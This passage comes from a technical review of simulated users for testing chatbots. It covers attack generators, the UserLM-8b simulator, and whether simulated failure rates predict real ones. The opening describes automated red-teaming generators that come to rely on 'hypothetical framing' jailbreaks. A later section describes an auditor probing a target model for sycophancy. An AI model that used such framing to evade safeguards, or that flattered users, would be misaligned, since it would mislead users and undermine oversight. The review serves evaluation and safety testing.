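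Length accounts for some of the decline. By the last update, attacks had grown to 1.9, 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the values at round 12 rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Their intervals all stay below 1 but extend slightly above 0.75, so a loss remains, though it may be less than a quarter. The correction is rough because the long attacks fell into one open-ended length band.

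The kinds of attack also changed. Automatic labelling sorted successful attacks into seven families. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successes in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. In run 1, 79% of the final successes used this framing, while run 3's successes fell into four families, none with more than 32%. Yet both runs kept almost the same share of their embedding diversity (0.64 and 0.62), so the average distance between embeddings evidently doesn't show whether a generator depends on one strategy or several.

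The trained generators were still much better than the untrained one at finding failures. Given eight attempts, they succeeded on all of the requests, while the untrained generator succeeded on between 15% and 23%. The untrained generator's extra variety was mostly in attacks that failed. The loss of variety matters more for defence, because a target that trains on similar attacks may not learn to resist different ones. Tava did not test this. There was also no comparison with a generator that faced an unchanging target, so the experiment doesn't show how much the target's adaptation contributed.

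The diversity values in these studies are not directly comparable, even when they are all based on cosine similarity. Ozcam and colleagues' final similarity of 0.54 corresponds to a distance of 0.46, while Tava's generators ended with distances of about 0.14. This does not mean that Ozcam and colleagues' generator was three times as diverse, because they compare attacks across all topics, while Tava compares attacks on the same request, which are bound to be alike. Padmakumar and colleagues also compare attacks within a goal, but leave out those that failed. Wang and colleagues' grid coverage has no equivalent in the other studies.

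### Branching a conversation

In a long conversation, a failure may depend on a user doing something unusual late, such as changing their mind just before a purchase. Starting new conversations until this happens is slow. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes DIVERT, a procedure that reuses conversations the tester already has. It requires no generator training, and the simulated user can be cooperative or hostile.

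DIVERT first runs several complete conversations for each task. It then picks a point in one of them, generates alternative user messages, and keeps the one least similar to the simulated user's original message. The conversation continues from that message as a new branch, and the tester can repeat the process at other points.

Branching saves exchanges because the opening is not replayed. If a conversation has 20 exchanges and the branch starts after the 15th, each branch needs five exchanges rather than 20, plus the short alternative messages. One hundred exchanges are enough for five separate conversations, or for one conversation and 16 branches, which gives 17 endings. If the branch starts after the second exchange, the same 100 exchanges allow only four branches, so branching saves almost nothing.

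More endings do not mean proportionally more information. All 17 endings share the same first 15 exchanges, so they can't reveal a failure that depends on a different opening. DIVERT compares each alternative message only with the original, not with the other branches, so two branches from the same point could be very similar. Because it picks messages that the simulated user did not write the first time, the share of branches that fail will not match the failure rate in ordinary conversations, even if the simulated user is realistic.

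## Comparisons of simulated users with what real users write

The experiments above compare generators with one another, or with people paid to provoke a chatbot. They included no sample of ordinary users' messages, so they could not measure how far a generator's output is from the distribution of those messages, $D$. Since 2025, several groups have used real conversations to measure that distance. Most study everyday tasks such as coding and shopping. When they count failures, they count tasks the assistant gets wrong, not harmful replies.

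### A model trained on the user's side

Microsoft's UserLM-8b, from October 2025, is a simulator that Naous and colleagues trained to write WildChat users' messages from a general statement of intent. They started with 478,498 English conversations from users in 192 countries. Many were near-duplicates, and one prompt template appeared in 81,196 conversations. After removing near-duplicates, they had GPT-4o write statements of intent for the remaining 384,336. They split the data by user, so the 343,951 training conversations included none from test users.

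Removing the duplicates probably made the model better at imitating people, but it also changed the mix of traffic the model imitates. A chatbot still has to handle a template that appears in 17% of conversations, even if a script sent most of the copies.

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with prompted assistants on six measures:

- First-turn diversity is based on the Jaccard overlap between 2,000 opening messages, but reported so that higher means more diverse.
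- Overlap with the intent is the share of words that the user's messages have in common with the statement of intent. Real users have a low overlap because they use their own words.
- Ending the conversation is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It is high if the simulator stops where the real user stopped and nowhere else.
- Naturalness is the average probability that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gives to a message being human.
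- For role adherence, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A simulator fails if it answers.
- For intent adherence, the assistant can't answer a question and suggests a different topic. A simulator fails if it accepts.

The human scores come from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations that UserLM-8b had not trained on.

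| | Diversity | Overlap with intent (lower is better) | Ending | Naturalness | Role | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 94.0 | 1.7 | – | 90.2 | – | – |
| UserLM-8b | 94.6 | 2.7 | 63.5 | 80.2 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 38.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 88.7 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 81.3 | 24.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 63.3 | 78.1 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 81.4 | 15.7 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 77.6 | 55.0 |

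When simulating a user, GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation, and in 61% of the role tests it started answering the question like an assistant. Larger assistant models were not better at simulating users overall. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on three measures and lost on three, and the larger Llama was clearly better than the smaller one only at sticking to its request. Fine-tuned simulators did improve with size, as UserLM-8b beat its 1-billion-parameter version on all six measures.

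Some of these scores are weaker evidence of realism than they appear. The diversity measure covers only the wording of opening messages, not their topics. The naturalness measure covers only messages of 50 to 200 tokens, because the detector needs that much text, so it leaves out the very short messages that people often send. The last two measures have no human score. Some real users would accept the assistant's suggestion of another topic, so a simulator that refuses 95% of the time may refuse more often than people do.

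### Pretrained and assistant models as starting points

Naous and colleagues also measured perplexity on real users' messages. For messages with $N$ tokens in total, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $x_i$ after seeing everything before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

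| With the intent given | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Base (pretrained) | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct (assistant) | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| UserLM-8b (fine-tuned from the pretrained model) | 4.3 | 7.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model predicted users' messages worse than the assistant version did, but it was the better starting point for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the assistant version in the same way gave a perplexity of 27 on PRISM, not much better than before fine-tuning.

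These results are compatible because they measure different things. Before fine-tuning, a model's perplexity depends heavily on whether it can predict what kind of text comes next. A pretrained model was trained on articles, code, forum posts and much else, and nothing in that training leads it to predict a short request to a chatbot. The assistant version was also trained on conversations, so it can predict the format. Fine-tuning teaches either model the format. Perplexity then depends on how readily the model learns to write as people do, which is harder for the assistant version because its earlier training taught it to write differently.

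That explanation is an inference, but two results support it. Giving the models the intent cut the pretrained model's perplexity on WildChat by half, from 98 to 48, and the assistant's by less than a fifth, so the pretrained model was the one that lacked context. The 1-billion-parameter pretrained model also had a lower perplexity (29) than the 8-billion one, although larger models usually predict text better. The scores before fine-tuning evidently reflect something other than knowledge of how people write. Naous and colleagues give a related reason for the result after fine-tuning, which is that assistants typically learn from synthetic data unlike users' messages, while people wrote much of the pretraining text.

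The starting model affected style most. The simulator that started from the 8-billion-parameter assistant scored 57 on naturalness, compared with 80 for UserLM-8b, and its overlap with the intent was three times as high. It was slightly better at keeping its role (95.5 versus 94.0) and its intent (97.8 versus 94.7).

### Task success with simulated and real users

UserLM-8b also made a chatbot fail more often. Naous and colleagues had it hold ten conversations with GPT-4o about each of 65 tasks, which were maths word problems or short Python programs. The assistant succeeded if any of its attempts was correct. Its success rate was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues argue that the second figure is the more realistic estimate because UserLM-8b behaves more like real users.

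No real users did these tasks, so the study can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The results for each type of task suggest another reason for the drop.

| | Maths: GPT-4o as user | Maths: UserLM-8b | Code: GPT-4o as user | Code: UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's score | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |
| Task information revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Conversations with added demands | 0.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% | 45.5% |

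Judging from the overall scores, about a third of the tasks were maths, and these account for roughly 70% of the drop. Every piece of information in the maths tasks was necessary, but UserLM-8b left out nearly a quarter of it, and no assistant can reliably solve a problem with a number missing. In the coding tasks, where both simulators revealed about the same amount of information, the score fell by only seven points. Some of that fall could come from demands the simulator added. If it invents a name for the function, a program that uses that name may fail tests that expect a different one.

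The researchers also restricted what UserLM-8b could write in this experiment. They discarded any message longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem and they wanted the details to emerge gradually. They also stopped it from ending conversations, repeating itself or starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here". The length limit rules out pasting in a whole word problem, which a real student may well do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the UserLM study, warns that a simulator that omits requirements can make an assistant appear to fail when the simulator is at fault.

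The closest test with people used different tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which an agent looks up and changes bookings or orders. The same agent, GPT-5.2, served these participants and 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing customers, reaching 77.8%, and worse with all four specialised simulators, including UserLM-8b.

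This supports half of the claim about UserLM-8b. Prompted assistants do make things too easy for the agent, at least on these tasks. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29%. But a lower success rate wasn't more accurate simply for being lower. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty and calculated

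$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are in bin $b$ and the two $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The expected calibration error, or ECE, was 0.140 for UserLM-8b and 0.096 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o gave the better estimate, though the uncertainties of 0.030 and 0.023 make the difference less than certain. Comparing groups of people with one another gave 0.081.

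UserLM-8b also scored 62 on an index that combines behaviour, outcomes and ratings of the agent, compared with 71 for GPT-4o and 93 for people. It gave almost twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the specialised simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8b was at a disadvantage because it had trained on vague intents and the test gave it detailed ones. The human comparison was also imperfect, since paid participants acting out a script may behave differently from customers with their own money at stake. If coding and maths resemble customer service, the success rate with real users on those tasks would lie somewhere between 57.4% and 74.6%, but nobody has measured it.

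Better instructions may not make prompted assistants more realistic as simulated users. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features became more like those of real users, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

### Realistic openings in unrealistic conversations

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows program tested whether more realistic messages would make a whole safety test more realistic. They used three generators, each of which wrote a message from a description. One was the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with many examples that each paired a description with a real WildChat message. The other two were pretrained models that the researchers fine-tuned on such pairs, Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000. For comparison, they asked Claude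 Haiku 4.5, an assistant model, to write realistic messages, both with and without examples.

All three generators based on pretrained models wrote messages that were much harder to distinguish from 100 real ones than Haiku's. Haiku did much worse than Llama even with the same number of examples, so Llama's advantage didn't come from the examples alone. It may not come entirely from Llama's lack of assistant training either, because the two models also differ in size and developer. The fine-tuned models followed the descriptions more closely than the prompted Llama did.

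The advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. The researchers had the generators recreate, from descriptions, 45 messages that one of the researchers had sent to Claude Code, a programming agent. All the generators did worse than on WildChat, and the prompted Llama generalised poorly. The fine-tuned DeepSeek did best, though with wide error bars. A developer whose users differ from WildChat's therefore has reason to distrust a generator's WildChat scores.

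The researchers then gave the prompted Llama to Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and tries to bring out bad behaviour in another. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the target was Claude Sonnet 4. For each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, they ran ten audits of up to 30 turns. The auditor described a message, Llama wrote several versions of it, and the auditor chose one. A judge model then read an audit alongside a real conversation and had to identify the audit.

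When the judge saw only the opening messages, it mistook the simulated user for the real one in 23% of pairs without the generator and in 47% with it. Random guessing would be wrong in 50% of pairs, so the judge could barely tell openings made with the generator from real ones. When the judge saw whole conversations, the generator made no difference.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the generator, the judge flagged the user's writing style less often, but it still flagged the harmful nature of the scenarios and the way the conversations escalated. It also tended to flag real conversations about harmful situations, so that objection reflects the judge as much as the audits. It rarely flagged unnatural escalation in real conversations, so escalation is more likely to be a flaw in the audits. The generator improved the wording of the user's messages, but the auditor still planned where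 the conversation went.

### Reactions to a bad assistant

A simulator learns from people who used an old chatbot, but a developer usually wants to test a new one. If the new chatbot behaves differently, a good simulator should change its behaviour as people would. Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google tested this in *ConvApparel* (2026) with 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes. The researchers sent about one task in five to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords and searched poorly. Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

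Meshi and colleagues built three user simulators from Gemini models. One had only instructions, one also received three similar real conversations at every turn, and one was fine-tuned on the human conversations. The two that used human data were closer to people on most statistics, such as the number of words per message and how often they accepted a recommendation. But both still differed from people more than groups of people differed from one another.

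In the main test, the two data-driven simulators had access only to conversations with the good assistant and then talked to the bad one. They showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. *ConvApparel*, Google's short account of the work (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), reports that the simulator with only instructions mostly failed to adapt and stayed unnaturally polite and patient. These results are encouraging for fine-tuned simulators, but the study tried only one kind of bad assistant. The frustration scores also came from a language model, whose ratings correlated only weakly with participants' own reports (a rank correlation of about 0.17). Human raters who read the conversations did no better.

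None of the simulators produced conversations that could pass as human. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate human conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. On average, it gave the simulated conversations a 0.4% probability of being human. Even a classifier that looked only at single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. A language model that had only been told what to look for was right 57% of the time, little better than guessing. The judge fooled by Petri's improved openings was also a language model given only instructions, so a trained classifier might have caught more of them.

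A detector's scores depend just as much on its training data. A classifier trained only on the instructed simulator's conversations gave the fine-tuned simulator's conversations an average 96% probability of being human. When the classifier was trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations, that probability fell to zero. UserLM-8b's naturalness score of 80 came from Pangram, which was trained to recognise text that assistants write, so the score shows that UserLM-8b doesn't sound like an assistant. A detector trained on UserLM-8b's own messages could give a very different result.

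### Twenty-four simulators compared

Detectors pick up anything that separates the two kinds of text, including trivial habits. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, instead compared how often real and simulated users behave in particular ways. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, covering requests, responses to the assistant, background information, style, and the function of each message (such as greeting or rejecting). The researchers turned the descriptions into embeddings and grouped them into 500 clusters. If $P$ gives the share of real conversations in each cluster and $Q$ the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is

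$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The score is 0 if simulated and real users are spread over the clusters in the same way and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 if they share no cluster. Mehri and colleagues used 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had each simulator pursue the same goals as the real users. They also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals, to find out how low a realistic score could be.

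| User | JS, coding | JS, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.387 | 0.579 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

The best simulator was about nine times as far from real users as other real users were in coding conversations, and about twenty times as far in writing conversations. UserLM-8b was the closest of the 24 simulators on writing, but it had trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test conversations. It did worse on coding despite that advantage. There, it matched people's style better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did (a distance of 0.356 versus 0.550), but was further from them in how it made requests (0.229 versus 0.126) and responded to the assistant (0.408 versus 0.279).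 Fine-tuning on users' messages seems to teach a simulator people's style more reliably than their behavior.

The other trained simulator's ranking depended heavily on the task. *HumanLM* (2026) tested its approach partly on replies to Reddit posts, where 111 people compared the simulator's replies with their own. Mehri and colleagues used a version that matched the best assistants on coding. In Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, the same version scored 47 out of 100, well below UserLM-8b's 62.

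The finding that larger assistants are no better at simulating users does not hold for all newer models. GPT-5.4 was closer to real users than its two smaller versions on both tasks, and the Gemma and gpt-oss families also improved with size. In the Llama family, however, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion one on coding (0.423 to 0.469), and the smaller Qwen models showed no clear trend with size. Even in the families that improved with size, the larger models were still far from matching real users.

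One small comparison supports using pretrained models even without fine-tuning. On writing, the pretrained Qwen3.5-4B had a lower divergence (0.557) than its assistant version (0.609). Mehri and colleagues call this preliminary because it involves one pair of models and one task. The perplexity results, in which the pretrained model without fine-tuning looked worse, measure how well a model predicts a particular message. This comparison adds to them by measuring what the models do when they play a user.

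The comparison between simulators may be the most useful part for a developer who wants varied test cases. In 30% of pairings, two simulators had a divergence below 0.10, so their users behaved much alike. Using several similar assistants as simulated users would add little variety. UserLM-8b differed most from the rest, with an average divergence of 0.41. An even mix of conversations from two different simulators was sometimes closer to real users than either simulator alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together scored 0.226 on coding, and Gemini with UserLM-8b scored 0.401 on writing. Combining two similar simulators, Gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a worse result than using Gemma alone.

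The clusters also show which behaviours a simulator misses or invents. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who ask for alternatives and reject proposed solutions. It missed users who are terse and give orders, and it invented users who greet the assistant, thank it warmly and say goodbye. If a chatbot fails mainly on curt, incomplete messages, tests with such a simulator would understate the problem.

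Part of the measured gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5-122B, and people adapt to their assistant. Comparing real users with each other doesn't correct for this, because they all used ChatGPT.

### Tests of newer assistants as users

The latest assistants are better at following a task but still don't write like users. Gul and colleagues gave simulators 2,000 intents from WildChat and held four conversations for each. A conversation passed as natural if at least one of three detectors gave it a score of 0.5 or more for being human. The best of the prompted assistants, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed 10.2% of the time. It conveyed the tasks accurately, but its messages were unusually polished and exhaustive.

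*MIMESIS* (2026) reports more mixed results, though as in the other comparisons, the best choice of simulator depends on what the simulated user has to do. On one benchmark of chatbot users, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 63 and 67, while several specialised simulators with 4 to 9 billion parameters scored about 93. On a set of document-writing tasks, the three assistants scored between 72 and 78 and beat most of the specialised simulators, some of which scored below 60.

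Gul and colleagues tried to get both qualities in one model, UserLM-2.0. They first trained it on WildChat users, much as UserLM-8b was trained, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the whole task and for fooling a detector. Zhu and colleagues used a related approach for their mental health simulator. When the detector stayed fixed, Gul and colleagues' model learned to beat it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps. The Anthropic Fellows had tried a similar method for single messages, but their training was unstable and they gave it up.

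UserLM-2.0 conveyed 88.0% of the task information and passed as natural 71.8% of the time. Gul and colleagues counted 46.2% of its conversations as valid, meaning that they were natural, had no basic errors, ended properly and covered at least 80% of the task. The figure for the best earlier simulator was 14.1%. The test favours UserLM-2.0 somewhat, because two of the three detectors have the same design as the one it was trained to fool, and fooling any one of the three is enough to pass as natural.

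UserLM-2.0, which was trained from the assistant model Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, shows that enough further training can overcome an assistant's habits in a simulator. Gul and colleagues did not run the same training on a pretrained model, so starting from one might have produced an even better simulator.

For red-teaming, the conversations used to train a simulated user may matter more than the model it starts from. Gul and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of WildChat to train UserLM-2.0, so it had no examples of users who abuse a chatbot. Even if its messages are natural, it would be a poor guide to the failures those users cause.

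## Checks against deployed chatbots: whether simulated failures predict real ones

A simulator can write like real users and still predict poorly how a chatbot fails with them. Checking this requires comparing how often a deployed chatbot fails with real users and with simulated ones. Few groups have the data for this, but Zhu and colleagues do because most of them work at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash.

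Predictive validity breaks down into four questions:

- Level: does the chatbot fail as often with simulated users as with real ones?
- Ranking: do the chatbots that fail most in simulation also fail most in real use?
- Mix: does each type of failure make up the same share of the total?
- Direction: after an update, does the simulation correctly show whether failures became more or less common?

A developer deciding whether a chatbot is ready for release needs to know its failure rate. Choosing between two chatbots requires only their ranking, while deciding what to fix first requires knowing the mix of failures. A simulator can get one of these right and the others wrong. Suppose two chatbots fail 2% and 4% of the time with real users. A simulator that estimates rates of 1% and 2% ranks them correctly but underestimates both rates by half. A simulator that estimates 3% for both gets the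 average rate right but doesn't show which chatbot fails less often.

### Correlation and KL divergence

Zhu and colleagues measure ranking with the Pearson correlation. If chatbot $i$ has failure rate $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ with real users, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

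The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Halving every simulated rate leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether the simulated rates are too high or too low overall. It is also an imperfect measure of ranking, because a single chatbot with an extreme failure rate can largely determine its value. If three chatbots have real failure rates of 1%, 2% and 10%, and simulated rates of 2%, 1% and 10%, the correlation is 0.98 even though the simulation ranks the two better chatbots in the wrong order.

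For the mix, they use KL divergence. Let $P(k)$ be the share of real failures that belong to type $k$, and $Q(k)$ the share of simulated failures. Then

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\ln\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

Suppose half of a chatbot's real failures are repetitive questions and half are bad advice, while in simulation the split is 75% to 25%. The divergence is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.75} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.25} \approx 0.14.$$

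If the simulated split were 93% to 7%, the divergence would be 0.67. It is zero only when the shares match exactly, and infinite if a type of failure that real users encounter never occurs in simulation. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result slightly, to 0.13 in the first case. Zhu and colleagues don't specify the order of $P$ and $Q$ or how they handled types with no simulated failures, so their values are mainly useful for comparing their own simulators.

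### The level of failures

In the Ash study, the failure rate is the percentage of the chatbot's messages in which GPT-5 found a problem from a list of more than 35 types. Real sessions had a rate of 3.02%. Simulators fine-tuned on real sessions produced rates of 3.07% to 3.31%, at most a tenth too high. Prompted assistants produced rates of 0.98% to 2.54%, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the failure rate by a sixth to two-thirds.

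The assistants prompted to simulate users were too agreeable. GPT-4o almost never became aggressive towards the chatbot, and all the prompted simulators tested for disagreement disagreed with the chatbot too rarely. The prompted simulators also committed to healthy changes more often than real users did. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports the same pattern for chatbots in general. It finds that simulated users are more easily satisfied and give much more positive feedback than real users, while UserLM is generally closer to real behaviour.

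Agreeable users may lower the failure rate by putting the chatbot in fewer difficult situations, and they also lower it by leaving some of its mistakes unrecorded. In Zhu and colleagues' list, inventing a detail about the user counts as a failure only if the user objects, and going in circles counts only if the user shows frustration. These definitions suit a company that wants to know what bothers its users. But they also mean that part of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned simulators may come from how often they complain, even if the chatbot behaves the same way with both.

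Tests of customer service agents avoid this problem because a fixed rule decides success. On τ-bench, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain all the information the task requires. But the user can distort the result more directly by giving the wrong details or abandoning the task. Zhou and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded more often with most prompted assistants than with people, and less often with UserLM-8b. On the related benchmark τ²-bench, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) separates failures caused by the customer from those caused by the agent, which helps explain the low success rates.

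| Customer | Agent's success rate | Failures attributed to the customer | Success rate without failures due to the customer or test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 21% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added method | 40% | 35% | 53% |
| UserLM | 22% | 75% | 70% |

UserLM's raw success rate is the least accurate of the three rows, 39 points below the rate for people. UserLM itself caused three-quarters of its failures, and removing them brings the estimate within 5 points. Plain Llama's raw rate is closer to people's, but its corrected rate is still 22 points too low. However, the percentages imply that the correction keeps only about a third of UserLM's conversations, compared with about four-fifths of those with people. If the discarded conversations involved the harder tasks, UserLM's corrected rate of 70% is too high.

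A simulator can also produce a plausible success rate while playing the user badly. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. On telephone support tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, although the two models scored 0.474 and 0.737 for how well they played the user. In one successful conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off Airplane Mode but never did. The most common kind of mistake by simulated users barely changed how often the agent passed. A simulated success rate that matches the real one is therefore only weak evidence that the simulator is realistic, and is worth checking against the conversations themselves.

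### The ranking of chatbots

Zhu and colleagues ran each simulator with 14 versions of their chatbot, built on models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT families, and compared the simulated failure rates with the real ones. They tested the simulator after fine-tuning and after each of three further rounds of training against a detector of simulated sessions. The "combined" row pools all four versions. The table includes the divergence in the mix of failures, and adds 95% intervals for the correlations, which come from the standard formula

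$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right), \qquad n = 14.$$

| Simulator | Correlation with real rates | 95% interval | KL divergence of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.484 | −0.06 to 0.81 | 1.566 |
| Kimi-K2, prompted | 0.564 | 0.05 to 0.84 | 0.453 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.629 | 0.15 to 0.87 | 0.542 |
| Fine-tuned only | 0.528 | 0.00 to 0.83 | 0.671 |
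| One detector round | 0.685 | 0.24 to 0.89 | 0.630 |
| Two detector rounds | 0.818 | 0.51 to 0.94 | 0.318 |
| Three detector rounds | 0.781 | 0.43 to 0.93 | 0.148 |
| Combined | 0.801 | 0.47 to 0.93 | 0.152 |

When Zhu and colleagues only fine-tuned Llama, they got the right level but a lower correlation than from prompting the original model. Two further rounds of training with a detector raised the correlation to 0.818 (an appendix gives 0.83 for the same simulator). On these numbers, the detector training helped the ranking more than the fine-tuning did.

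The numbers are too uncertain to prove that, however. With only 14 chatbots, a true correlation of 0.6 could easily show up as 0.8 or 0.4. The intervals for prompted Llama and for two detector rounds mostly overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, because both simulators were tested on the same 14 chatbots, and a set that was unusually easy to rank would raise both correlations. Testing the difference properly requires knowing how strongly the two simulators' failure rates correlate with each other, which the study doesn't report. A standard test for correlations that share a variable would find the difference significant only if that correlation were nearly 0.9 or higher.

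The intervals also don't account for chance variation between training runs. Zhu and colleagues trained each simulator once, and retraining it on the same data with a different random seed could make its ranking of the chatbots more or less accurate. The 14 chatbots aren't fully independent examples, since several share a model family. If all the chatbots from one family fail more often, a simulator can reach a good correlation by detecting that one difference.

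Choosing the best round adds a further bias. The correlation peaked after two rounds and the mix was closest after three, but a developer can learn this only by comparing the simulated failures with the real ones that the simulator was meant to predict. The combined simulator avoids that choice and does almost as well as the best round on both measures. It also draws on four times as many sessions, so some of its advantage may come from less noise.

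*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides a larger test of ranking, though it ranks questions instead of chatbots. Paid participants answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The dataset covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations. The simplest forecast of a person's accuracy with the chatbot is the chatbot's accuracy when given the question directly, which requires no simulated user.

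The chatbot's accuracy alone was a poor forecast of the accuracy people reached with it. The two differed by 21 percentage points on average when the chatbot, tested alone, could answer only with a letter, and by 10 points when it could answer freely. GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama, but the gap shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbots, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. People left out information that GPT-4o needed and caught some of Llama's mistakes. Across questions, the chatbot's accuracy alone correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy people reached. If the two differed only by random variation, a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94 would be expected.

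Chang and colleagues then built a simulated user. Before fine-tuning, it overestimated how well people would do. Fine-tuning on part of the data raised its correlation with real accuracy by 22 to 26 points on questions it had not trained on. This supports fine-tuning more clearly than the Ash study does, and the test had many more items to rank. But the setting was easier, because the training data came from the same experiment, with the same two chatbots and kinds of question. A developer testing a new chatbot would not have such data.

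Fine-tuning on a company's own logs can also fail badly. In *Development of an Evaluation System for a Fan-Engagement Chat Application*, Fujita, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots from OSHIAI, a Japanese app in which fans chat with AI versions of idols and streamers. They used two simulated fans. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions, and the other was a very small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, fine-tuned on a month of the app's conversations. After each ten-turn conversation, a judge scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as speaking style and memory.

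Four of the chatbots were the most popular on the app. The researchers created the fifth with an automatic setup feature and expected it to be worse.

| Chatbot | Total with Gemini as the fan (out of 30) | Total with the fine-tuned Gemma as the fan (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Popular 1 | 29 | 17 |
| Popular 2 | 29 | 27 |
| Popular 3 | 30 | 21 |
| Popular 4 | 30 | 19 |
| Automatic setup | 29 | 30 |

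When Gemini simulated the users, almost every mark was a 5, so the test hardly distinguished the chatbots. With the fine-tuned Gemma, the chatbot that the researchers expected to be worst got a perfect total. The other four got low marks, but these are weak evidence of their quality because the simulator often wrote nonsense and sometimes printed the placeholder that had replaced personal details in its training data. Gemma's individual messages did use the vocabulary of real fans, while Gemini's did not, and Gemini never started the role play that is common on the app. Fujita and colleagues say they could not verify that the scores were valid. The study's only evidence of real users' opinions is the chatbots' popularity, which may depend more on the performer's fame than on the chatbot.

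### The mix of failure types

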